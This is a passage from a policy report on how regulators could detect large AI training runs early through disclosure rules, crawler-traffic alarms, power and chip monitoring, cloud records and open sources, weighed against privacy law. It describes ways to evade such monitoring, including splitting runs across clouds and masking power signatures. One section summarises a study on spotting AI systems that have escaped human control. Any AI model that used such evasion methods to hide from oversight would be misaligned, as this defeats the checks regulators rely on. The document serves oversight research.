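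Enforcement is weak in California because AB 2013 does not assign it to an agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that honestly disclosed copyrighted books in its training data could face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it may prefer to risk the penalty.

AI disclosures are harder to check than American food labels, which reformers often hold up as a model. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, but no one can reliably work out the full contents of a training set by questioning the finished model. Even though food can be tested, regulators found in 1994 that 48 per cent of the products they sampled misstated their vitamin A or C content, and the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions against misleading labels between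 1998 and 2008.

Shen and colleagues also point out that developers train many versions and may release only the last. A law triggered by release therefore does not cover experiments and models kept inside the company, however large the training runs were.

### Records an investigator can ask for

An official with a reason to investigate can look beyond a company's summary to the records that building an AI system leaves behind. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these records for criminal investigators, drawing on the research literature and 20 existing descriptions of AI development. The list therefore shows what might exist in a given case, not what every company keeps.

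Several of the records date from before the training run. A feasibility study or list of requirements may state what the model is for. Buying a dataset may leave records of an application, a price negotiation and a payment. The seller's server may log the download, and the developer may need extra storage for the data. An advertisement for data labelers can remain on a recruiter's website. If the developer rents its training hardware, there will be a contract, payments and later a record of use.

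An investigator who found a large purchase of text and a contract for thousands of chips, both signed in the same quarter, would have much better evidence of a large training run than either document would provide alone. The feasibility study might show what the text and chips were for.

Many of these records also exist in two places. Staeves and colleagues note that any party involved in acquiring raw data may still hold it, so an investigator can compare a developer's account with a seller's. But Article 91 lets the Commission question only developers of general-purpose models. To get records from a data broker or a cloud company, officials would usually need a court order, a criminal investigation or a separate power over that business. These normally require some prior suspicion, so the records are better for confirming a warning than for raising one.

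### The shortest useful notice

A developer could give a regulator most of what it needs in five lines, filed confidentially 30 days before a run above a set threshold:

- **Data volume:** the number of distinct tokens, and the total the run will process including repeats.
- **Sources:** the share from archives, crawling, users, licences, paid work and synthetic data, with any restricted biological data listed separately.
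- **Collection dates:** the first and last month of each collection, with the names of any crawlers.
- **Planned compute:** the expected FLOP, and the number of parameters the model uses per token.
- **Start date:** the day on which pre-training should begin.

Officials can check the lines against one another. Suppose a company planned to train a model with 600 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the run would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company had entered 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an official could ask about the difference before training started. Officials could also compare the collection dates with crawler traffic, and the sources with vendors' records.

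The developer could add a hash of its dataset, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could recalculate the hash after the run to check whether the data had changed. Matching hashes would not prove that the developer trained only on that data. Shen and colleagues recommend research into cryptographic proofs that every step of training used only the declared data, but such proofs are not yet practical for the largest runs.

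Because plans change, the company should also report any delay of more than a month or any increase of more than 50% in planned compute. Regulators would still learn little about danger from the notice, apart from the line on biological data. It would be most useful for deciding which companies to question and which models to test early.

The EU has the best existing basis for requiring this notice. The technical documentation it requires already covers data volume, sources and compute, and Article 53 lets the Commission amend the list of required contents as technology develops. The Commission could add collection dates and the planned start of training, then use Article 91 to demand the information when a company notifies it of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would probably need a change to the Act to get the notice a full month before every run, because Article 52 gives companies two weeks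 to notify the Commission after they know they will reach the threshold.

In the United States, a president could issue a new order under the Defense Production Act, using the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports as a starting point. The powers the order would rely on were due to expire in September 2025, so it would depend on Congress having renewed them. California could amend SB 53, which already applies to developers that have started training and intend to pass 10²⁶ operations. China could use its existing rules to ask for the volume and sources of data, but only from companies that provide a service to the public.

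A company that trains a model only for its own use might owe no notice in Europe or China, because the rules there depend on a product reaching the market or the public. SB 53 is broader in this respect because it defines a developer by the computation used in training, whether or not the model is released. A legislature that wanted warning of the largest runs would need to base its rules on computation too, and require notice when a company plans to train.

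## Deciding when a rise in collection is a warning

Unless a law makes developers announce training runs in advance, a regulator has to infer them from what it can measure. Crawler traffic, orders for expert work and queries to a competitor's model all rise and fall for ordinary reasons, so the regulator needs a rule for how large a rise must be before it questions an organisation. It also needs to know how often the rule will flag an organisation that is doing nothing unusual.

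### Choosing a baseline and a threshold

A baseline is the amount of data the regulator would expect an organisation to collect if it were not preparing anything new. The obvious choice is the organisation's own average over the previous year. A new organisation has no such average, so the regulator would have to compare it with similar organisations. For example, a new search engine would be compared with other young search engines.

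A moving average of recent months can miss gradual growth. A developer that increased its crawling by 3 per cent a month would double it in two years without rising far above its recent average. A baseline fixed at an earlier date avoids this problem, but it goes out of date as the industry grows. According to HUMAN Security, training-crawler volume rose by 136 per cent during 2025, or about 7.4 per cent a month, so a crawler that only kept pace with the others would have more than doubled its traffic that year.

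The analyst can allow for this by dividing each crawler's count by the median growth of comparable crawlers. The median is safer than the total, because a surge by one large crawler would raise the total and make every other crawler appear to shrink. But if all the large developers doubled their collection at once, as they might in a race, the median would double too and none of them would stand out. The regulator should also watch the unadjusted totals for this reason.

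A threshold sets how far above the baseline a figure must rise before someone acts on it. Lowering the threshold catches more real preparations but also flags more harmless organisations. The right setting depends on who is monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which would be accusing its own customers.

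If analysts have enough harmless examples, they can measure how often a threshold would raise a false alarm and set it accordingly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated data centres with no large training run and set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of those records exceeded. A regulator could do the same with past traffic from search engines, archives and academic crawlers. It would be much harder to measure how many real preparations a threshold catches, because developers seldom publish when a training run began.

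### A rule for small, lasting rises

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule that factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Each month the analyst subtracts the baseline and a small allowance from the latest figure and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it would go negative. The analyst raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit. In symbols, S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k), where S(t) is the running total, x(t) the month's figure, μ the baseline and k the allowance.

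The invented series below shows how many pages one crawler fetched each month, adjusted for general growth, with a baseline of 100. The figure normally varies by about 10 points (its standard deviation), the allowance is 5 and the limit is 40.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 98 | 104 | 110 | 96 | 112 | 115 | 109 | 118 | 116 |
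| Pages minus 105 | −7 | −1 | +5 | −9 | +7 | +10 | +4 | +13 | +11 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 34 | 45 |

The alarm comes in month 9, after five months in which the crawler averaged 114. An analyst who waited for a single month to reach 130, three standard deviations above the baseline, would have had no warning. The isolated high figure in month 3 had no lasting effect because the next month brought the running total back to zero.

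With the same settings but no adjustment for growth, a crawler that merely kept up with the growth of 2025 would trigger an alarm in its fourth month.

Raising the limit produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases. If the monthly variations are independent and follow a bell curve, a limit of 40 gives one false alarm per organisation about every 28 years, so a regulator monitoring 1,000 organisations would get about 36 a year. A limit of 50 reduces this to about 13, but a lasting rise of 10 points then takes about ten months to trigger an alarm instead of eight.

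Real crawler traffic is more erratic than a bell curve predicts, so these rates are optimistic. A jump like ClaudeBot's in June 2026, when its share doubled in a month, would exceed either limit immediately, whatever its cause. The analyst could cap how much one month can add to the total so that a brief re-crawl cannot cause an alarm alone, but this would also delay the alarm for a genuine surge.

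An eight-month delay would be too long for a newcomer that crawls the web from scratch, which might need only four and a half months to collect the text for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. However, a newcomer's traffic would rise many times over, enough to trigger even the simplest rule in the first month. The CUSUM is better suited to an established company's gradual build-up, but established companies have the least need to collect new data.

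### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when few organisations are preparing a large run. In an invented example, a regulator monitors 1,000 organisations, 5 of which are preparing one. The monitor flags 60 per cent of those 5 and 5 per cent of the other 995, which gives 3 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

| | Preparing a large run | Not preparing one | Total |
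|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | about 50 | about 53 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 945 | about 947 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of about 53 alarms, or 6 per cent, are true. The false alarm rate of 5 per cent applies to the harmless organisations, which outnumber those preparing a run by 199 to 1. An official could easily misread it as meaning that 95 per cent of alarms are true. Even if the regulator halved the false alarm rate without missing any more runs, only 11 per cent of alarms would be true.

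The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an organisation is not preparing a run. It lowers the chance of a run only from 0.5 per cent, the figure before any monitoring, to 0.2 per cent.

The result depends heavily on whom the regulator monitors. Suppose that the same 5 runs are all at 20 established AI developers and the regulator monitors only those companies. Monitoring would again detect 3 of the 5 runs, with less than one false alarm on average, so 80 per cent of alarms would be true. But these more reliable alarms would add little, because a regulator would already know to ask 20 well-known companies about their plans.

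### Requiring a second kind of evidence

Suppose the regulator can also check who has contracts for large numbers of chips. This contract check (also invented) catches 90 per cent of organisations preparing a large run and flags 1 per cent of the rest. If its errors are independent of the data monitor's, the regulator can combine the two in several ways.

| Rule for an alarm | Runs caught, of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
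|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitor alone | 3 | 50 | 6% |
| Contract check alone | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Either one | 4.8 | 59 | 7% |
| Both | 2.7 | 0.5 | 84% |

Requiring a positive contract check as well as a flag from the data monitor removes enough innocent organisations that most of those left on the list are preparing a large training run. It also misses almost half the runs, because the contract check cannot find the two that the data monitor never flagged.

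On these figures the contract check is better than the data monitor at everything, but one reason to use the monitor as well is that it saves staff time. If each contract check takes an official a week, checking only the 53 flagged organisations takes about one working year, compared with about twenty for all 1,000.

The 84 per cent holds only if the two tests' errors are independent, and they probably would not be. A company expanding its search engine crawls more pages and also rents more chips, so both tests would flag it for the same harmless reason. In the worst case, all ten organisations that the contract check wrongly flags are among the 50 that the data monitor wrongly flagged. About ten false alarms would then survive both tests, and only around a fifth of alarms would be true. The number of runs caught would change much less, staying between 2.5 and 3.

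A regulator would struggle to measure how independent its tests are. If they were fully independent, both would wrongly flag the same organisation in about one in 2,000 cases, so a year of monitoring 1,000 organisations would provide too little data to measure the overlap. It would be safer to choose tests with different causes of error. For example, a leaked project plan would be better corroboration for a surge in crawling than a surge in network traffic, which the crawling itself can cause.

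Odds are easier to work with when there are more than two signals. The odds that an organisation is preparing a run start at 1 to 199. An alarm from the data monitor is 12 times as likely if the organisation is preparing a run (60 per cent against 5), so it multiplies the odds by 12. The contract check multiplies them by 90. The resulting odds are 1,080 to 199, or the 84 per cent in the table. An analyst can add further signals in the same way, as long as each multiplier accounts for what the earlier signals have already shown.

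*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on one definitive measure. The report is about forecasting when very capable AI will arrive, a less precise problem than finding a particular training run, and it offers this advice as a judgement without testing it. Combining signals reduces errors only if the signals fail for different reasons.

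### Detecting a run by its power use

Other signals come from the chips and the buildings that house them. Kimpson and colleagues use a data centre's electricity use to detect large training runs. In such a run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. A data centre that answers users' questions has no such rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

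Their program looks for the rhythm in five-minute power records. It cuts each record into overlapping 16-second frames, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, and searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one frame to the next. The frequency can change because overheated or faulty chips slow a run down by varying amounts. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent once the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The program caught every run with that much drift. Whatever the drift, it caught at least 96 per cent of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

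If 1 per cent of harmless five-minute records trigger an alarm, a harmless data centre will set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 records. Kimpson and colleagues instead add up the evidence over time, as a CUSUM does. They give each record a score of 1/(2√p), where p is roughly the share of harmless records that look at least as suspicious, and multiply the scores together. A record with p = 0.01 scores 5, so five of them in a row give 3,125, which is above the alarm level of 1,000. A typical harmless record scores about 0.7 and lowers the product. This method produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

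Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked well. An operator who made extreme changes to the amount of work between pauses could hide up to 73 per cent of the five-minute records. The combined test still caught 44 per cent of such runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. In a trial with a very small language model, this method also required 93 per cent more training tokens to reach the same result. Hiding a run from a power meter could therefore increase a developer's need for data, although the developer might meet that need by reusing data it already has.

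These results are strong, but the evidence behind them is weak because every power record was simulated. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Some harmless work, such as running a model over a large batch of test questions, may also have a regular rhythm. A battery between the meter and the chips could flatten the rhythm completely. The method cannot by itself determine the size of a run, so permitted small training jobs would also set it off.

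### Chip counters and cloud records

Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters that NVIDIA chips already keep, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 jobs on nine chip models and trained a program to tell training jobs from all others. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others, without reading any code or data. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest unfamiliar jobs, some of which they had disguised.

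This method's alarms would also be less reliable where training jobs are rare. More than 60 per cent of the jobs in their collection were training, but if only one job in a hundred at a cloud company were, about three quarters of the program's alarms would be false.

A cloud company can read these counters on its own machines. But a regulator monitoring a company that runs its own data centre needs chips the company cannot tamper with, because a company that controls all the software could send false readings.

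Cloud companies also have records from before the run, because a customer has to reserve chips. The contract sets an upper limit on the computation. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 58 days. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government make cloud companies verify such customers, partly so that officials could identify new risks earlier. But according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), American cloud companies are still not required to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

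A customer can also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees a job above the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report, and cites a game-theoretic model from RAND in which a developer could hide a large run as many small ones. Companies that do not share information would struggle to notice this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that even if they did share it, each would first have to recognise training on its own chips. Splitting a run also makes training harder for the developer, because the parts must exchange results over ordinary internet connections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, far smaller than the leading models.

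Purchases of chips can give the earliest notice, because the buyer has to install and connect them before training. The American institute MIRI expects advanced AI to kill everyone if development continues as it is. Its *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips in person. The chips could also report roughly where they are by timing signals to several distant servers, though a well-equipped owner could currently fake the location. But most chips that can run a model can also train one, so a purchase does not show which the buyer intends.

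| Signal | Lead time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Several months for a newcomer that crawls from scratch, often none for an established developer | Records of network companies, publishers, vendors or model providers |
| Chip purchases | Usually months, but the chips may serve many runs | Sales or customs records, or inspections |
| Cloud contracts | From the reservation to the start of the run | Customer and billing records of every large cloud company |
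| Chip counters | None, works seconds after a job starts | The cloud company's cooperation, or chips that resist tampering |
| Power readings | None, works minutes to a day after the run starts | A meter on the building's supply that the operator cannot alter |

The power and chip-counter methods give the most direct evidence of training, but that evidence comes too late to give advance warning. It could still confirm or dismiss an earlier suspicion, and because a large run lasts for months, confirmation could come before the run ends.

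### What anyone can find out from public sources

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available material, such as job advertisements, company filings, research papers and planning applications. It requires no legal powers, which makes it attractive to regulators that lack them and to researchers outside government.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. The study came from a programme at the British organisation Arcadia Impact and drew on existing literature and interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI. It lists 12 traces of escaped systems and rates how feasible each is to observe and how much it would reveal.

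The study rates only two traces as both easy to observe and highly revealing. They are conversations that users have published and work that is far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. Both concern the behaviour of a system that is already running, so neither exists before a model has been trained. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are the closest to evidence of preparation, but the study rates them as only moderately revealing, though easy to observe.

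Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources are "complementary, not primary", because companies keep many of the most revealing records private. This probably also applies to training runs, though they studied a different subject, interviewed few people and have not tested the ratings against a confirmed case.

*China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is closer to the present problem. Hannas, Chang and colleagues built a database and a prototype "watchboard" for spotting developments in Chinese AI. They chose organisations by their reputation, publications and stated aims, relying mainly on Chinese-language sources, and described the work of about 30.

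Such a list helps an analyst who sees an unfamiliar name in a crawler's records check whether its owner has worked on large models. It is less useful for early warning. The entry on Alibaba, for instance, records a model with a trillion parameters in June 2021 and one with ten trillion five months later, but both figures come from announcements of finished work. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed something important in a provincial laboratory. A list made in 2022 also leaves out newer companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were both founded in 2023.

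Public sources work best as a quick first check on an alarm. If a crawler's traffic has tripled and its owner has just announced a search engine, an official can find the likely explanation in an afternoon. Finding no announcement proves little, since a company may have good commercial reasons not to announce its plans.

### Whether data signals add anything once compute is watched

A regulator with full records of chips and cloud contracts would already have better evidence than data collection can provide, because a developer can train without a new crawl but still needs the chips. If the regulator in the invented example already knew about four of the five runs from compute records, data monitoring could add only the fifth. It would have a 60 per cent chance of catching that run and would still produce about 50 false alarms, which is more than 80 useless enquiries for each additional run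 found. If the fifth developer were deliberately hiding, the chance of catching it would be far below 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, the regulator would make about 250 useless enquiries for each additional run.

Data signals are most useful where records of computing are missing. A power meter works only at a building that the regulator knows about, and a cloud company's records do not cover a developer that uses its own chips. A crawl or a large purchase of text can point to an organisation that no one had thought of as an AI developer, giving the regulator a name to look for in chip sales and electricity contracts. These signals do not show where the training will take place, because a crawler may run on rented machines in another country.

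Distributed training could make clues from data collection more valuable. Sastry and colleagues warned that large runs would be harder to detect if developers could spread them over many data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they could become physically undetectable within a decade. A distributed run still needs as much data as a concentrated one, but either can use downloaded archives, so dispersing the chips does not make the collection more visible.

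Data requests can also show what a model will be about, which chip orders cannot. An order for 50,000 chips could be for a chatbot or a model of dangerous viruses, but a request for restricted virus sequences suggests the latter. Watching the custodians of a few such collections would cost much less than counting crawler traffic and would produce far fewer alarms.

On balance, a regulator that has to choose should require reports on chips and cloud contracts first. Counts of general crawling would then be worth adding only if a company such as Cloudflare could supply them cheaply from records it already keeps, and mainly to identify newcomers. Until cloud companies have to report, data signals are worth more, because the regulator often has no other information.

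### What each level of confidence would justify

A data alarm can prompt further scrutiny without leading to an accusation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a compute threshold similarly, as a way to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny.

The regulator can work out how much evidence an action needs by comparing the gain from acting on a real case, B, with the loss from acting on a harmless one, C. The action is worthwhile when the chance of a real case exceeds C/(B + C). Suppose an enquiry about a real run is worth 20 times what the regulator and the company together lose from a needless enquiry. The break-even point is then about 5 per cent, so the 6 per cent from the data monitor alone would justify a letter. If the gain from inspecting a real run only equals the loss from a needless inspection, the break-even point is 50 per cent.

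The levels in this table are judgements, but they follow the same principle.

| Chance that a large run is being prepared | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | One data alarm | Check for relabelled crawlers, failed requests and repeat visits, search public sources, send an informal question |
| 10% to 50% | Data and chip signals that may share a harmless cause | Send a formal request for information, ask vendors and cloud companies about that organisation |
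| 50% to 90% | Two signals with different causes of error | Require the data volume, planned compute and start date, and agree on safety tests |
| Above 90% | The developer's confirmation, or a contract and a detailed plan | Inspect, require tests before release, and monitor power during the run |

Every response in the table assumes the regulator has the legal power to make it. An official who can't legally demand records can still send the informal question, and a company's refusal to answer would be a reason to look further, though not proof of anything.

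Timing also limits the choice. If a newcomer starts a crawl that will take four and a half months, monthly figures would show it after one month. Allowing two weeks to check the figures and 30 days for the company to reply leaves about two months before the crawl ends. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and they want triggers to be observable events specified in advance. For data collection, a trigger might be a running total above the limit for two months in a row, or any request for restricted virus data from an organisation with no record of working on viruses.

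These percentages measure how likely a company is to be preparing a large run, not how dangerous the run would be. If one large run in ten were dangerous enough to stop, an 84 per cent chance that a company was preparing one would mean about an 8 per cent chance that it was preparing a run that should be stopped. The regulator would need evidence from the model itself, such as test results from an early version, to justify an order to stop.

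## Privacy costs, practical costs and ways to reduce them

Regulators can't question anyone about a surge in crawling unless someone has recorded it. How much the record reveals about people who have nothing to do with AI depends on who keeps it and how much detail they pass on. The table compares five designs, from least to most intrusive.

| Design | Personal data exposed | Who pays | Evidence it yields |
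|---|---|---|---|
| Published traffic totals | None, if each total covers many visitors | The network company that publishes them | Trends in the shares of declared crawlers |
| Aggregate reports from network companies | None to the regulator, though the company has to process its own logs | The network company, unless the state reimburses it | Requests, distinct pages and refusals for each crawler, under fixed definitions |
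| Threshold reports from developers and vendors | Names of company contacts, and of workers if the form is badly designed | Developers and vendors | Named organisations, amounts, purposes and dates, but only from those who file |
| Targeted demands for records | Records on one suspected collector and on anyone who shared its addresses | The record holder, the regulator and the courts | The customer behind a crawl, once there is a suspicion |
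| Bulk inspection of traffic | The sites that everyone on the network visits | Internet providers and their customers, or taxpayers | Heavy traffic from unsuspected collectors, without the pages or the purpose |

Bulk inspection of traffic by internet providers exposes the most personal data, yet for a declared crawler it would be worse evidence than an aggregate report from Cloudflare. Encryption prevents a provider from seeing which pages a crawler requests, but Cloudflare can see requests to sites on its network and count the distinct pages without passing on any visitor's address. Bulk inspection would also cover crawls of sites outside Cloudflare's network and crawls that operators route through household connections, but to find those household crawls, the provider would have to keep records on the households.

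### How a monitor becomes a collector

A person reading an article and a program copying it leave the same kind of line in a server's log. A monitor that keeps every line to find the programs also records what people read about their illnesses, debts and religion. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that keeping records of people's communications for policing can deter them from expressing themselves freely. The judges mentioned whistleblowers and people bound by professional secrecy in particular, and thought the effect grew with the amount of data.

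Cloudflare handles an average of 81 million requests a second. If a monitor copied its logs at 200 bytes a line, the copy would grow by about 1.4 petabytes a day. In 75 minutes, it would reach the size of the training text for a 10²⁶ FLOP run under the 20:1 rule. Even if bots made 90% of the requests, about 8 million lines a second would record requests made by people.

People also find new uses for stored data. Google recorded its users' locations for services such as maps. Police then began asking Google which phones had been near a crime scene, with what American courts call geofence warrants. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first such warrant in 2016, then 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police and tax offices with no interest in AI would probably ask for data from a central record of what people read online.

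*The Great Scrape*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the law should treat scraping personal data as surveillance, and that websites have a duty to guard against it, for instance by watching for bots. A site that watches for bots uses a log it already has. The risk to privacy increases when someone combines the logs of many sites, because they can then follow an IP address from a clinic's website to a bank's to a newspaper's.

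### A server log, field by field

A monitor doesn't need most of the sensitive data in a log to identify a declared crawler. The table shows what a monitor could keep from one invented request.

| Field | Example | Use in attribution | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 203.0.113.45 | Check against an operator's published list, or find the network | The result of the check, or the network's name |
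| User-agent string | Contains "GPTBot" | Gives the claimed name | The name, for known crawlers only |
| Signature, if the crawler signs | Valid | Ties requests to one published key | Where the operator publishes the key |
| Time | 6 October, 14:03:27 | Little | The day |
| Page requested | An article on depression | None | The number of distinct pages |
| Referrer (the page the visitor came from) | A list of symptoms | None | Nothing |
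| Status code | 200 (page delivered) | None | The numbers delivered and refused |
| Bytes sent | 48,210 | None | The daily total |

The site or network company can reduce the data this way before sending anything to a regulator. A day of one crawler's visits then becomes a single entry, such as "GPTBot, address confirmed, 41,200 requests, 34,900 pages delivered, 31,000 of them distinct, 6,300 refusals, 1.7 gigabytes." That is enough to run a CUSUM and to spot a crawler that is downloading the same files repeatedly.

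A company can disguise an IPv4 address by dropping the last of its four numbers, but this leaves 256 possible addresses and usually still identifies the network. Replacing the address with a hash is no safer, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can hash them all in minutes to find the match. To prevent this, the company would need to mix a secret key into the hash and destroy the key regularly. Standard software can estimate the number of distinct pages visited from a summary of a few kilobytes, so the company does not need to keep a list of every page.

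Totals that are too small can still identify people. For example, a report that one visitor from a law firm's network read three pages on a small site about bankruptcy describes a single person's reading. Network companies should therefore report each crawler's total across all their sites, which is the figure needed for an early warning anyway.

Removing detail from traffic logs to protect privacy works poorly for an undeclared crawler that identifies itself as a browser and uses residential IP addresses. To recognise it, an investigator needs the full IP addresses, the exact times and the order of the pages, which would also expose a human reader. Investigating the crawlers that are hardest to attribute therefore does the most damage to privacy.

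An investigator could limit the loss of privacy by asking for records in stages. Google and the police developed this kind of procedure for geofence warrants. Google first supplied locations without names, then more detail on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of the few users still on the list. For a suspected crawl, the investigator could ask for counts by network, then the detailed pattern for a few groups of addresses labelled with temporary codes, and finally the name of one customer. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from a blog at the University of North Carolina, reports that Justice Jackson objected to Google's version because no judge supervised the narrowing. A scheme for crawlers could require a judge's approval at each stage.

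### American law on reports and searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company's search of its own records, a principle lawyers call the private search doctrine. But a court can treat a company's search as the government's own if the government encouraged it or took part in it enough.

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains how this affects laws that make companies report crimes. Online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find, but the law does not make them look for it. Appeals courts have upheld the duty for this reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one of them wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

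De Mello Barreto writes about people who misuse AI services, but the distinction applies to crawlers too. A law could fairly safely require Cloudflare to hand over monthly counts it already compiles. A law ordering it to examine every visitor for signs of AI training would look much more like a government search. A voluntary search might also become a government search if an official kept asking the company to pursue particular visitors.

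Requiring companies only to report what they find gives them a reason not to look. Cloudflare would keep looking for bots because it sells tools against them, but a proxy service could stop keeping records of its clients.

Congress could require such records, as it did for banks in the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three reasons for the ruling: the government needed legal process to get the records, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. A requirement to report data purchases above a threshold could meet all three conditions, but a store of everyone's web traffic would fail at least the second, because it would not be limited to specific kinds of transaction.

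Privacy is a harder question for the records of individual readers. American courts long held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this "third-party doctrine" to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. De Mello Barreto draws three tests from the opinion: how revealing the information is, how broad and comprehensive it is, and whether its collection is inescapable and automatic.

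Logs of people's reading across many sites would do badly on all three *Carpenter* factors. They can reveal an illness or a political opinion, they cover almost everyone, and servers record each visit whether or not the visitor knows. Logs of a company's crawler reveal what the company copies, which is not very personal. A court applying *Carpenter* would therefore probably accept counts for named crawlers but be suspicious of a demand for every visitor's records.

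*Chatrie* strengthened this protection in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search by obtaining about two hours of a man's location data from Google. The Court rejected the arguments that the period was too short to matter and that he had given up his privacy by turning on the feature that recorded his location. It did not decide whether the police's warrant was valid, so a search of this kind may still be lawful with a valid warrant.

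The law on web records is less settled than the law on location. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. But NC Criminal Law says *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on applying the third-party doctrine to digital information. Until the Supreme Court decides a case about browsing or searching, a regulator that relied on *Kurtz* would risk having its evidence excluded.

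The company that holds the records also has rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on the spot, because it gave owners no chance to object first. A law on targeted demands would have to give website owners and vendors that chance.

### European rulings on traffic data

The EU once required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records covered traffic data (who communicated, when and for how long) and location data, but not content. The Court of Justice annulled that law in 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025, *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*). It objected that the law applied to everyone without distinction, put too few limits on officials' access, and did not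 require companies to protect or delete the data properly.

The 2020 ruling on laws in France and Belgium set out what a national government may order. The more a measure intrudes, the more important its aim has to be.

- To meet a serious and genuine threat to national security, a state can order companies to keep everyone's traffic data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body.
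- To fight serious crime, it can order them to keep the traffic data of particular groups or places, or the IP addresses assigned to everyone's internet connections.
- To fight ordinary crime, it can require records of customers' identities.

The Court also applied the ban on general retention to companies that host websites, so a government cannot avoid the ban by ordering those companies to retain the data. The Court allows automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only in response to a serious threat to national security.

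Monitoring for early warning of AI training would be hard to justify under this scheme. Training a large model is legal, so monitoring for it would not be fighting crime. A government would also struggle to show that an unknown company's future model is a genuine and foreseeable threat to national security. If the government had evidence about a particular developer, it could order that developer's records preserved and would not need everyone's.

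The Court of Justice of the European Union gave governments somewhat more freedom in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). France wanted to identify people who shared copyrighted files. The Court allowed companies to keep IP addresses for this purpose if they held each category of data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that no one could combine the categories into a profile. Officials could use the addresses only to identify a suspect, and could not track the pages a person visited. This limit on tracking would seriously hinder a search for hidden crawlers, because the sequence of pages is often the best evidence that a household address is carrying a scraper's requests.

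Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, would extend the separation test to all traffic and location data. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his opinion of 3 September on a Belgian law. He thought the law failed even this more generous test because it did not require separation and let companies decide, in some circumstances, which data to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges. Even if they adopt it, data that must be kept separate would be of little use to a monitor that has to combine addresses, times and pages to find a crawler.

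*Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports that Germany's cabinet has adopted a bill that would make internet providers keep IP addresses for three months. If a crawler went through a proxy network, these records would lead only to the households whose connections it used.

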